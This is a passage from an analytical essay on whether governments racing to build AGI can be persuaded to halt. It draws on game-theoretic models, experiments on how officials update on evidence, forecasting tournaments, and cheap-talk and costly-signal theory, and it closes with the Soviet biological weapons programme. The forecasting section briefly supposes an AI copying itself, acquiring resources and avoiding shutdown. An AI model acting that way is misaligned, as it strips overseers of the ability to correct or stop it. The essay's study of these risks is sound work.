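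Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. The paper models a race that has already started, in which each player chooses when to deploy AGI and the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A bigger catastrophe therefore doesn't delay deployment, and only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Tan expects that even a serious accident, if it didn't end the world, wouldn't slow the race. Tan proposes liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize with the loser. Both are deals or threats, which persuasion could at most help to bring about.

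If Tan is right, there is little point in convincing a racing government that the danger is greater than it thought. But his result depends on the follower being unable to reduce the risk by waiting, and that may be wrong for two reasons. First, a state with a rival close behind may skip tests it would otherwise run. Second, either project could cause the catastrophe. If each carries an independent 10 per cent risk, q is 19 per cent and the threshold for halting alone is 10 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one, so that only the winner's mistakes matter. In the comments, its author accepts that without this assumption, halting alone could be best over a range of high risks.

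A further reason appears only when players can watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Danger arises when the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. As the risk rises, the game goes through stages much like those above. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or hold back. At high risk, it is no longer an equilibrium for each firm to race at full speed whatever happens.

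A firm that pauses lets its rival pull ahead, but the rival, now alone at the frontier, has its own reason to slow down, because continuing would destroy it. So a state might halt first even when q equals p, expecting that a frightened rival would soon stop too. This works only if the rival fears the same catastrophe and cares about it as much. It also helps if each side can see what the other is building, since Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while.

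### A model of a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence, a ban lasting until it is safe to proceed, would be in a state's own interest. They consider two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that must each choose to race or pause. The frontrunner is at least as capable as the laggard.

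Four quantities determine the payoffs. The capability gap combines the frontrunner's lead in areas such as computing power, research and wealth. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing does no harm, to 1, where the winner takes all. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence has no upper limit, and a value of 1 is as bad as a safe victory is good. Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how superintelligence can be built. The greater this uncertainty, the less a lead guarantees victory.

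In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance that its system will be catastrophic if it wins, while a state that pauses runs no risk with its own system. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes on this scale. The estimate in an earlier survey was a 31 per cent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable guess, but the surveys don't establish it, because their forecasts are about AI in general rather than a system built by a state in a hurry.

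The model has four possible worlds. In "Preemption", both states race because they fear the rival's victory more than catastrophe. In "Trust", each will pause if the other does, as in the assurance game. In "Safe Harmony", catastrophe would be so bad that both pause without needing reassurance. These three correspond roughly to the three ranges of the simpler game. The fourth, "Subversion", is possible because the two states can differ in strength. The frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees its one chance to overtake.

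The formulas in the paper's appendix can be used to calculate when states in these worlds would pause. With two equally capable states, a winner who takes all, and low uncertainty (0.1 in the paper's units), a state will pause alongside a pausing rival once the harm from catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If the rival is racing, the threshold is about 8.9 times. Roussel and colleagues set the value of losing at zero, whereas the simpler game set mutual restraint at zero, so the thresholds are about 4 and 19 on the earlier scale. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

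If the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time when both states made the same choice, it will pause once the cost is above 1.4, even if the laggard is racing. The laggard will race against a pausing frontrunner until the cost is above 3.6. Between these figures, the result is Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. An argument about danger would therefore work at a lower cost on the country that is ahead, which may be surprising if its government talks about keeping its lead.

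This result should not be taken too literally, because a state that pauses in the model does not really stop. Against an equally capable rival that is racing, it still has an 18 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, and if it does, its system is certain to be safe. This is why pausing alone can be worthwhile, even though it does nothing to make the rival's system safer, and why the frontrunner can pause and keep most of its advantage. Pausing in the model is closer to building with great care than to a moratorium, which would mean giving up the lead that makes such care possible. The argument of the previous section applies to a moratorium, and a state with a racing rival might have no reason to stop.

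The model also uses the risk that a racing state accepts to determine how much speed it gains, so a more dangerous race is a faster one. If the risk is 30 per cent instead of 15, the cost needed for a mutual pause falls from 1.6 to 0.6, but the cost needed for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to about 21. In the model, a government that learned that racing was twice as dangerous would be less willing to pause alone, because its rival would also have become much faster. There is no obvious reason to assume this, since new evidence that current methods are unsafe would not make anybody's computers faster.

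Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest when the harm from losing control seems great enough, and that this perceived harm is rising. The outcome depends on what governments perceive, whatever the true danger. Persuasion could therefore work in principle, if it convinced governments that the harm would be great enough. The model does not establish whether governments actually behave this way.

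### Whose costs and benefits?

The simple game and the model of a moratorium both treat a state as a single decision-maker weighing gains and losses. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation and point out that an American president, who faces an election every four years, may make short-term choices that contradict the country's long-term interest. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies' choices, but note that states, firms and researchers are running several overlapping races with different incentives.

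Suppose the country would lose 12 in a catastrophe, which puts the game in the assurance range. A president who expects to have left office by then, and gives the loss only half the weight, will act as though it were 6. For him, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if an adviser proves that the country should accept a mutual halt, the president may still have reason to race.

Company leaders may also value winning differently. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that fast progress to superintelligence could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If that made winning worth three times as much to the head of a laboratory, he would prefer a mutual halt only if catastrophe were worse than 27, instead of 9. The essay's author replies that most government officials aren't thinking about living longer when they make these decisions,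 but laboratory heads very well might be.

The calculation is still useful, because one can redo it for whoever makes the decision. It is less helpful when no single person or group decides and the policy instead comes out of a struggle between ministries, companies and legislators. The result may match no one's idea of the best choice. Washington's tightening and loosening of chip controls looks more like the product of a struggle like this than the choice of a single decision-maker.

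### Disagreement about the danger

People also disagree about p and C, and small disagreements have large effects. If W is 1, an official who thinks the risk of racing alone is 20 per cent needs to believe that a catastrophe is 4 times as bad as victory is good before he prefers a mutual halt. At 5 per cent the ratio rises to 19, and at 1 per cent to 99. Researchers' estimates cover this whole range, so a government that wants to race can cite a respectable expert's figure to justify racing.

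Better evidence could narrow the range for p, but C is partly a matter of values, because it depends on how much worse someone considers human extinction than living under a foreign dictatorship. Someone who counts all the people who might live in the future will set C very high. Someone responsible for a country's security may not, and an argument that changes their estimate of p could leave their C unchanged.

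The choice to race or halt also depends on beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Abraham and colleagues extend their game over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. If it is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the prospects of victory and catastrophe have little effect on the choice, which depends mainly on ordinary returns from AI in the meantime, such as export income.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it, and Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as a fixed fact, so neither team's calculations include disagreement. Both teams suggest that future work should allow the two sides to hold different beliefs.

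The claim that perceived danger is rising is therefore important. Roussel and colleagues support it with an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement two months later in which the heads of leading laboratories ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite polls in which 43 per cent of respondents worried that AI would cause extinction and 61 per cent of Americans saw a threat to humanity. Their other evidence is government action, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley summit and the founding of AI safety institutes in several countries.

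More people are worried than before. But two of the seven people who wrote the paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and they may be inclined to see momentum. The government actions date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration published "Winning the Race". Almost all of them were ways to study or monitor AI, which a government can do while it races. A poll that asks whether people are worried about extinction doesn't measure how much worse they think it would be than defeat by China, and both models depend on that comparison.

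## How far evidence and argument move officials

In the previous section's models, an official's willingness to halt depends on how likely he thinks a catastrophe is and how bad he thinks it would be compared with losing the race. Persuasion has to shift one of these judgments, sometimes by a long way. The simplest case to analyse is a listener who changes his mind in a perfectly rational way.

### A perfectly rational listener

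Bayes's rule is the standard account of how a rational person should combine new evidence with an existing belief. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) relies on one consequence of the rule. Averaged over everything the evidence might show, a person's belief after seeing it (the posterior) equals their belief before (the prior). If an official expected next week's report to raise his estimate of a danger, he would already have a reason to raise it today.

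This puts a ceiling on persuasion. Suppose the official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and would halt if he came to put it at 40 per cent. Let h be the chance that the evidence takes him that far. His estimate can't fall below zero in the other cases, so his average posterior is at least 0.4h. It has to equal 0.1, so

0.4h ≤ 0.1, which means that h ≤ 0.25.

By the official's own reckoning, no evidence of any kind has more than a 25 per cent chance of bringing him to a halt.

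Kamenica and Gentzkow show how a persuader can reach a limit like this one. In their example, a judge believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report his findings honestly, but he can choose what to investigate. If he always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30 per cent of defendants. If he designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, she convicts 60 per cent, even though she knows how he designed it.

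A completely reliable test of AI would likewise convince the official only 10 per cent of the time, by his own estimate. To reach 25 per cent, an adviser would need a test that always raised the alarm when the danger was real and also raised it in one in six cases when it wasn't. Three in five alarms would then be false, so an adviser who cared about the truth as well as the halt might well refuse to use such a test.

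But the 25 per cent is the official's forecast, which is only as good as his prior. If the danger is real, a decisive test will always reveal it and convince him. An adviser who is 90 per cent sure of the danger expects such a test to convince the official nine times out of ten, while the official expects it to do so once in ten. Both are reasoning correctly from their own priors. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* explains that nobody can expect new information to push their own belief in a particular direction, but that this limit need not apply to what they expect of another person's belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (2016) finds that when the two sides start from different beliefs, a persuader can often gain by choosing what to test, even where he would gain nothing if they shared a starting belief.

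The limit on persuasion matters most when no decisive test exists. Nobody can test whether people would lose control of a superintelligence, because none has been built. Tests on today's systems are indirect evidence, which a reasonable official can discount.

The ceiling also assumes that the official's threshold stays fixed, but Bayes's rule governs his estimates of facts and doesn't restrict what he values. By the rule in the previous section, his threshold would fall from 40 per cent to 10 per cent if an adviser convinced him that a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, instead of one and a half times. He would then be ready to join a mutual halt without learning anything new about AI.

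Arguments can also change minds without adding new facts, an effect the calculation leaves out. A perfect Bayesian has already worked out everything that follows from what he knows, so such an argument cannot move him. Real officials haven't done this, and one might believe that a lead of a few months would be decisive, and also that rivals can copy a leading model soon after it appears, without noticing that the second belief undermines the first. Pointing this out could quickly change his mind about racing, but it should work only once, and best on people who haven't thought much about the subject.

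### Evidence that officials had no reason to resist

Economists have tested how real officials compare with this ideal. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of Brazilian municipalities. In their first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own town. They could then buy the result of a real study with lottery tickets from the researchers. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about 36 dollars.

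After learning a study's result, the officials moved on average about a third of the way from their own guess towards it. About a quarter of them did not move at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, though not nearly enough. One study from Colombia was about 11 times as large as one from Jamaica. The researchers calculated that a Bayesian would have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to his prior, but the officials gave it less than twice as much.

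The second experiment tested whether evidence changes policy. In late 2016 the researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818 at a convention, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Several good studies had shown that the letters work. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked local officials whether their towns were using the letters. In towns whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent were. Attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the effect across everyone invited was about 4 points.

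This is strong evidence that information can change what a government does, and that the change can last. The conditions were also close to ideal for persuasion. The researchers chose the letters partly because they were cheap, easy to send and not politically sensitive, and the mayors had already said they wanted more tax revenue. The session came from an organisation the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

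The first experiment gives a rough idea of how much evidence it would take to change an official's mind about AI. An official who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and reads a study estimating it at 50 would raise his estimate to about 23 per cent if he moved a third of the way. If each further study with the same result moved him a third of the remaining distance, he would pass 40 per cent after the fourth study. However, officials may not revise beliefs about extinction the way they revise beliefs about test scores, and about a quarter of them would presumably still be at 10 per cent.

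Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for systematic mistakes in this updating. They questioned 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which finance development projects. Only about a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw invented results two percentage points above or below their own average guess, and then assigned the probabilities again.

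Participants in Vivalt and Coville's study changed their views more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six studies a typical participant would think a programme about 9 per cent more effective than a Bayesian with the same prior would. The participant would also be overconfident, with a range of likely effects 31 per cent narrower. Neither bias appears in all of their calculations, and Hjort and colleagues did not find the good-news bias when they tested for it in Brazil.

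If the bias is real, officials who are proud of a national AI programme may give more weight to news of its successes than to news of its failures. Officials who ignore the margin of error may also trust a shaky estimate of risk as much as a solid one, which could strengthen a warning if the estimate is 20 per cent but weaken it if the estimate is 1 per cent.

Vivalt and Coville also found that policymakers were surer of their initial beliefs than researchers were, although they knew less about the programmes. Participants responded more sensibly to uncertainty when the experiment gave them the number of people in a study instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Vivalt and Coville add that senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like those in the experiment. An AI that prepared such briefings might do more good by correcting these errors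 than by arguing for a conclusion.

### Evidence that officials would rather not hear

Few officials would have to give up something they believed in to adopt reminder letters or school meals, but a government that had promised to win an AI race would have to in order to accept a case for halting AI. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed 690 American state and local policymakers on issues closer to this situation: needle exchanges for drug users, a ban on genetically modified food, and rent control. Some of them, chosen at random, first read the conclusions of university experts who had studied the questions. The findings, which suit different political parties, were that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, genetically modified food is safe to eat, and rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing.

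The message moved policymakers towards the experts' position on all three subjects, regardless of which party the finding favoured. The shifts were small, at 4 to 9 per cent of the distance between strong opposition and strong support, and the smallest, on needle exchanges, could be due to chance. Republicans and Democrats were about 29 per cent of that distance apart on both needle exchanges and rent control, more than three times the largest shift.

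Gaines, in *Does Expert Opinion Matter to Politicians?*, writes that the policymakers who had agreed least with the experts moved the most. Lee's detailed results support this for policymakers' beliefs about what experts think, especially on rent control. In their views on the policies themselves, opponents moved about as much as people who had been undecided, or slightly more. Lee also warns that members of the party already closer to the experts had less room to move, so the survey can't rule out partisan bias. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis and got almost identical results, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't test the finding on new people.

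A newer experiment found a larger effect. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes how researchers showed 232 elected local officials in the United States either strong or weak evidence about crime reduction, self-defence laws, cash assistance and rent control. The strong evidence came from several large studies, and the weak evidence from single small studies or anecdotes. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Conservatives rated even the strong evidence for cash assistance as less convincing, but ideology made little difference on the two policies that conservatives favour. The researchers expect partisan pressure to be stronger in prominent national disputes.

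Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, expected politicians to reject evidence that contradicted their attitudes, but to accept it as more accumulated. According to Quartz's *Researchers have shown that politicians don't let facts get in the way*, 954 Danish local politicians took part in experiments on whether private firms should deliver public services. The politicians did misread evidence that went against their views, but to the researchers' surprise, they held to those views more firmly when given more of it. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports largely the same results for ordinary voters.

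Motivated reasoning is the habit of interpreting information so that it supports what one already wants to believe. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that it is harder to correct in politicians than in the public. Knowledge does not seem to correct it. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, found that American officials knew more facts than the public but were just as divided by party over them.

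The Danish and American experiments may not contradict each other. Lee told people what experts had concluded about a narrow question, whereas the Danish politicians had to interpret evidence about private provision, which left and right have long disputed. Superintelligence is a newer issue, and many officials have probably never taken a position on it, which should make them easier to move. Rivalry with China is more like the Danish case, because many officials have built careers on a view of it. An adviser might therefore find officials open to evidence about how AI systems behave but not to evidence about Chinese intentions, although the choice between racing and halting depends on both.

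In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the Danish researchers, still think evidence works in the end. They argue that few Danish politicians could stay credible if they kept denying unambiguous evidence for long, and they point out that growing evidence of global warming has persuaded millions. But an AI catastrophe might come within a few years of the first clear signs, which would be too soon for evidence that needed decades to overcome politicians' resistance.

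### Officials and the public

Most experiments on foreign policy opinions use ordinary citizens because they are much easier to recruit than officials. This shortcut is reasonable only if the two groups respond alike. In a 2022 review, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 effects from experiments run in the same form on the public and on political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, the two groups responded differently in only 19. He also found that American foreign policy leaders and the public held similar opinions on foreign policy in surveys from 1975 to 2018, once he had adjusted for demographic differences.

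Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed Kertzer's main result but questioned what it meant. They removed effects that were not real tests of political judgment, which left 139. Only 28 of these had clearly moved the public and only 30 had clearly moved elites, and two groups that both ignore a message will look alike. In 19 of the 30 effects that moved elites, the public responded differently.

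That last figure probably exaggerates the gap. In a small sample, an effect often looks clear because chance has inflated it, and comparing it with an uninflated effect produces a difference. Even so, the review cannot show that officials and citizens respond alike to arguments that work. Most experiments with AI persuaders have used members of the public, so their results may not apply to cabinet ministers.

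A 2025 study closer to national security, *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, compared employees of the US State Department with ordinary Americans. Both groups judged the same hypothetical conflicts, whose features the researchers varied at random to see which ones mattered. The State Department employees were more opposed to military action against democracies and had stronger preferences about war and peace in general. The study did not try to change these preferences. Strong preferences may be harder to shift, but people who hold them might also listen more carefully to new evidence.

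### Months of argument about AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from forecasters and researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting near-term events, and most of the others were experts on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. For several months they estimated the chances of human extinction, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. The institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts.

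By the end, the superforecasters and experts had exchanged millions of words, but their views had hardly converged. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, about eight times as high. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger they considered.

The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, covers 22 participants. The concerned participants, all experts, gave a median estimate of 20 per cent for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. After weeks of work, neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

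The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants forecast that learning the answer to one of their top questions would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20.

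These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to talk governments into a halt. The participants were intelligent and well informed, and they had plenty of time. None had a weapons programme to protect or a rival state to fear if they changed their minds, yet they still did not agree. The averaging rule shows how far apart they were. A sceptic at 0.12 per cent who followed Bayes's rule would see at most a 0.3 per cent chance that any evidence would bring him to 40 per cent.

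Argument could probably move officials further than the projects suggest. The institute chose the second project's participants because they disagreed, so they were likely to be unusually stubborn. They had also thought about AI risk before, and most had probably heard the main arguments. If argument works mainly by making people think through what they know, it had already had most of its effect on them. Officials new to the subject could move much further, in either direction, depending on which arguments they hear.

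The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30 per cent, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a major fall in population. Part of the dispute was therefore about timing. An adviser might get further with a sceptical official by asking what he would want to have ready before the danger arrived than by arguing that it is near. That approach could win support for research, monitoring or a plan for a future halt, but it would be a weak argument for stopping now.

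### From tax letters to national security

Two conditions that helped the evidence persuade mayors would be missing from a debate on superintelligence. The letters gave the mayors more of something they wanted, whereas a halt would require officials to give up a technology that they expect to make their country richer and safer. The mayors could also stop sending the letters if they did not work, but a government that halted might not be able to catch up with a rival that had kept going.

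The evidence about AI would be weaker. Officials in Brazil and the United States responded most to studies with large samples, but nobody can study a large sample of superintelligences. Lee could tell policymakers that experts had reached a conclusion, while a truthful adviser on AI would have to tell them that experts in the field had not reached one.

In the experiments, the mayors heard a presentation and the American policymakers read a short message, and no lobbyist or rival adviser argued against either. In a real debate, the armed services, companies and officials who favoured an AI programme would reply to warnings about it, and some of them would know the head of government personally. Their opposition might eliminate the modest effect seen in the experiments.

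Persuasion may also achieve more with governments than it did in the experiments. Lee's message took a few seconds to read, and the mayors' session lasted 45 minutes. A government adviser could have months to answer an official's objections and present new evidence as it appeared. An official who decides on war might take more care over a warning of extinction than a survey respondent takes over rent control. But a longer effort would not necessarily achieve more, since the Danish politicians became more resistant as the evidence accumulated and the forecasters' months of debate achieved little.

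How much a modest shift matters depends on where officials start. If strong evidence moves someone one point on a seven-point scale, an undecided official becomes a mild supporter, which could be enough to change a close vote. An official who was moderately opposed becomes slightly opposed and still votes no. The experiments don't show how many officials start out undecided about halting AI, because none of them asked. Finding out would take a survey of the people who advise the American and Chinese leaders, and a president or a Politburo member has little reason to answer one honestly.

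The closest equivalents in AI policy to the tax letters are measures that require little of a government and serve aims it already has, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or protecting them from theft. After a good briefing, a government might adopt these measures without giving up the race, much as some of the mayors adopted the letters.

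## Why convincing one government is not enough

Even if an adviser convinces one government that superintelligence could be catastrophic, which the experiments suggest most advisers would fail to do, that government may still have good reason to race. In the two-state game, with the same numbers as before, a government whose C lies between 9 and 18 wants to match its rival's choice, but it has to choose before it knows what the rival has chosen.

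### How much trust a halt requires

Let t be the government's own estimate of the probability that its rival will halt. If the government halts, it gets zero when the rival halts too, and −0.9 − 0.1C when the rival races. If it races, it gets 0.9 − 0.1C when the rival halts and −0.15C when the rival races. Halting is better when

(1 − t)(−0.9 − 0.1C) > t(0.9 − 0.1C) − (1 − t)(0.15C),

which simplifies to

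t > (0.9 − 0.05C) / (0.05C).

The middle column of the table gives this threshold. The last column gives it for the harder case in which a second racer adds no danger, so q and p are both 10 per cent and the threshold becomes 9/C.

| C | Confidence needed if q is 15% | Confidence needed if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 12 | 50% | 75% |
| 15 | 20% | 60% |

The more a government fears the technology, the less it has to trust its rival before it can halt. With q at 15 per cent, a government that comes to see catastrophe as 15 times as bad as defeat, instead of 10 times, can halt on a 20 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. It still needs some trust until it sees catastrophe as 18 times as bad as defeat, and if a second racer adds no danger, it needs some trust however bad it thinks catastrophe would be.

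The rival makes the same calculation. If its own C is below 9, it will race whatever the first government does. A well-informed first government will therefore put t at zero and keep racing, even after the adviser has convinced it. The rival may race simply because it is less frightened, without being hostile. Even if the adviser convinces both governments, each still has to know that the other is convinced. Two governments with C at 10 could both want a mutual halt but keep racing because neither is 80 per cent sure that the other will stop.

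### What a promise is worth

Telling each other that they intend to halt might not help the governments, for reasons the game theorist Robert Aumann explained in 1990. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) sets out his example, in which two players each choose a safe option or a cooperative one. If both cooperate, they get 9 each, and if both play safe, they get 7 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 8.

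A player who means to play safe still hopes that the other will cooperate, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. Honest and dishonest players therefore have the same reason to say "I will cooperate", and Aumann concluded that an agreement to do so "conveys no information about what the players will do". The same is true of the two-state game. At C = 12, a state that races can expect to lose 0.3 if its rival halts and 1.8 if its rival races, so a government that had secretly decided to race would still want to sign a declaration in favour of halting.

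Economists call messages like this cheap talk, because they are free to send and bind nobody. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that cheap talk would work anyway. A player who expects the other to believe its promise does best by keeping it, so the promise can be self-fulfilling.

Charness tested this on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students, who changed partners between rounds. In the main version, one member of each pair wrote down which option they intended to play, and then both chose. Both cooperated 86 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when nobody sent a message. The result was just as strong with payoffs in the same proportions as Aumann's, where a player needs to be seven-eighths sure that their partner will cooperate before cooperating makes sense. In the two-state game, that threshold corresponds to a C of 9.6.

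An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had 160 people in Manchester play two nearly identical games in which both partners announced their intentions. In the first game, a player who meant to play safe gained nothing by misleading the other. In the second, as in Aumann's example, such a player did gain. When both players promised to cooperate, they kept the promise more than 96 per cent of the time in the first game but less than half the time in the second. Charness later used the second game's payoffs in Barcelona, with only one partner sending a message, and 84 per cent of pairs cooperated. He offered several possible reasons for the difference, including the use of paper instead of computers, but could not settle on one.

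Two of Charness's other results matter more for governments. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised did so. And when the sender had to choose before writing the message, like a state that already has a secret programme under way, both players cooperated only 38 per cent of the time.

Talk can therefore help two governments that both prefer a mutual halt. But the students could see both players' payoffs, so they knew whether their partner had a reason to cooperate. A government knows only its own payoffs, so it cannot tell whether it is playing the game in which most people keep their promises or the one in which most break them.

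### Incentives to mislead, and promises that expire

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. States have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies both reasons to superintelligence.

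Rival governments would have reason to discount anything they told each other about their AI programmes, not only promises to halt. A government that was behind might exaggerate its progress to get better terms, and one that was ahead might conceal its progress to avoid alarming its rival. A government that feared the technology might pretend not to, in the hope that its rival would make concessions.

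The second problem remains even if both governments are completely honest, because circumstances change. Suppose both halt at C = 12, and safety research during the halt cuts the risk of racing alone from 10 per cent to 5. Racing alone is now worth 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, more than the zero from continuing to halt. The research has turned the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and the government that resumes first gains. Both governments could have foreseen this when they agreed to halt, so the agreement would have to include a plan for resuming together, and each side would have to trust that plan too.

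States often keep bargains because the other side can retaliate. In an agreement to limit AI development, whether it can depends on how much a head start is worth. If a lead of a few months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner thought it might be, the other side would have no time to respond to a breach. If followers can catch up, it can resume its own programme, and the breach gains little. An adviser who convinced both sides that leads don't last would weaken the case for racing and make promises easier to trust.

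### Signals that cost something

If a hostile state can make the same promises as a peaceful one, actions may be better evidence of a state's intentions. A costly signal is an act that a hostile state would be unwilling to take just to appear peaceful, such as scrapping weapons it would need for an attack. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such signals can reassure when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

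Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain and test how cooperation can reveal a state's intentions. Each of two states is either benign, preferring mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, or hostile, preferring exploitation. Neither knows the other's type. They play two rounds, and the stakes in the first can be lower than in the second. If the first-round stakes are tiny, a hostile state will cooperate in order to cheat later, so cooperation doesn't reveal its type. If they are huge, even a benign state will not risk cooperating. Somewhere in between, only benign states cooperate, so each side learns the other's type. Kydd argued that such a middle range always exists, however suspicious the two sides are initially.

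Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly American undergraduates, play this game for money. The players told each other apart much as Kydd predicted. Benign players accounted for less than 60 per cent of cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also trusted cooperative moves more when the stakes were higher. But suspicion prevented cooperation more often than the theory predicts. When a player began with only a one in three chance of facing a benign partner, two benign players still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at the middling stakes that suited them best.

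A government might signal that it does not intend to race by shutting down a large data centre or admitting foreign inspectors. There could be few signals that are both safe enough to send and convincing. If a few months' lead is decisive, a government that shuts down its best data centre for half a year is taking an enormous risk. If it isn't, a government that secretly intends to race can do the same at little risk.

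*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that a leader can reveal an honest intention to cooperate just by announcing it, provided that companies then make expensive adjustments because they expect cooperation. An announced halt might well have this effect. Investors would sell shares in AI companies and chip makers would cancel new factories, and these losses would hurt a government even if it were bluffing. A state that could run its secret programme without private investors would be less exposed to them.

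### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relied almost entirely on promises. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, and Britain then proposed a treaty to ban them. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, when it negotiated the final text with the Americans. Members promised not to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft.

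The Soviet leadership under Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty took effect in March 1975, and the Soviet Union violated it from then on. Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Raymond Zilinskas, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

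Much of this work went on under civilian cover. Ken Alibek was first deputy chief of Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical agency, until he left in 1992 and fled to the United States. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes his two versions of identity papers, one listing him as a civilian employee and the other giving his military rank. He says the programme stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax. The book's claims need some care, because Alibek also describes plans to load anthrax onto intercontinental missiles, and Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead.

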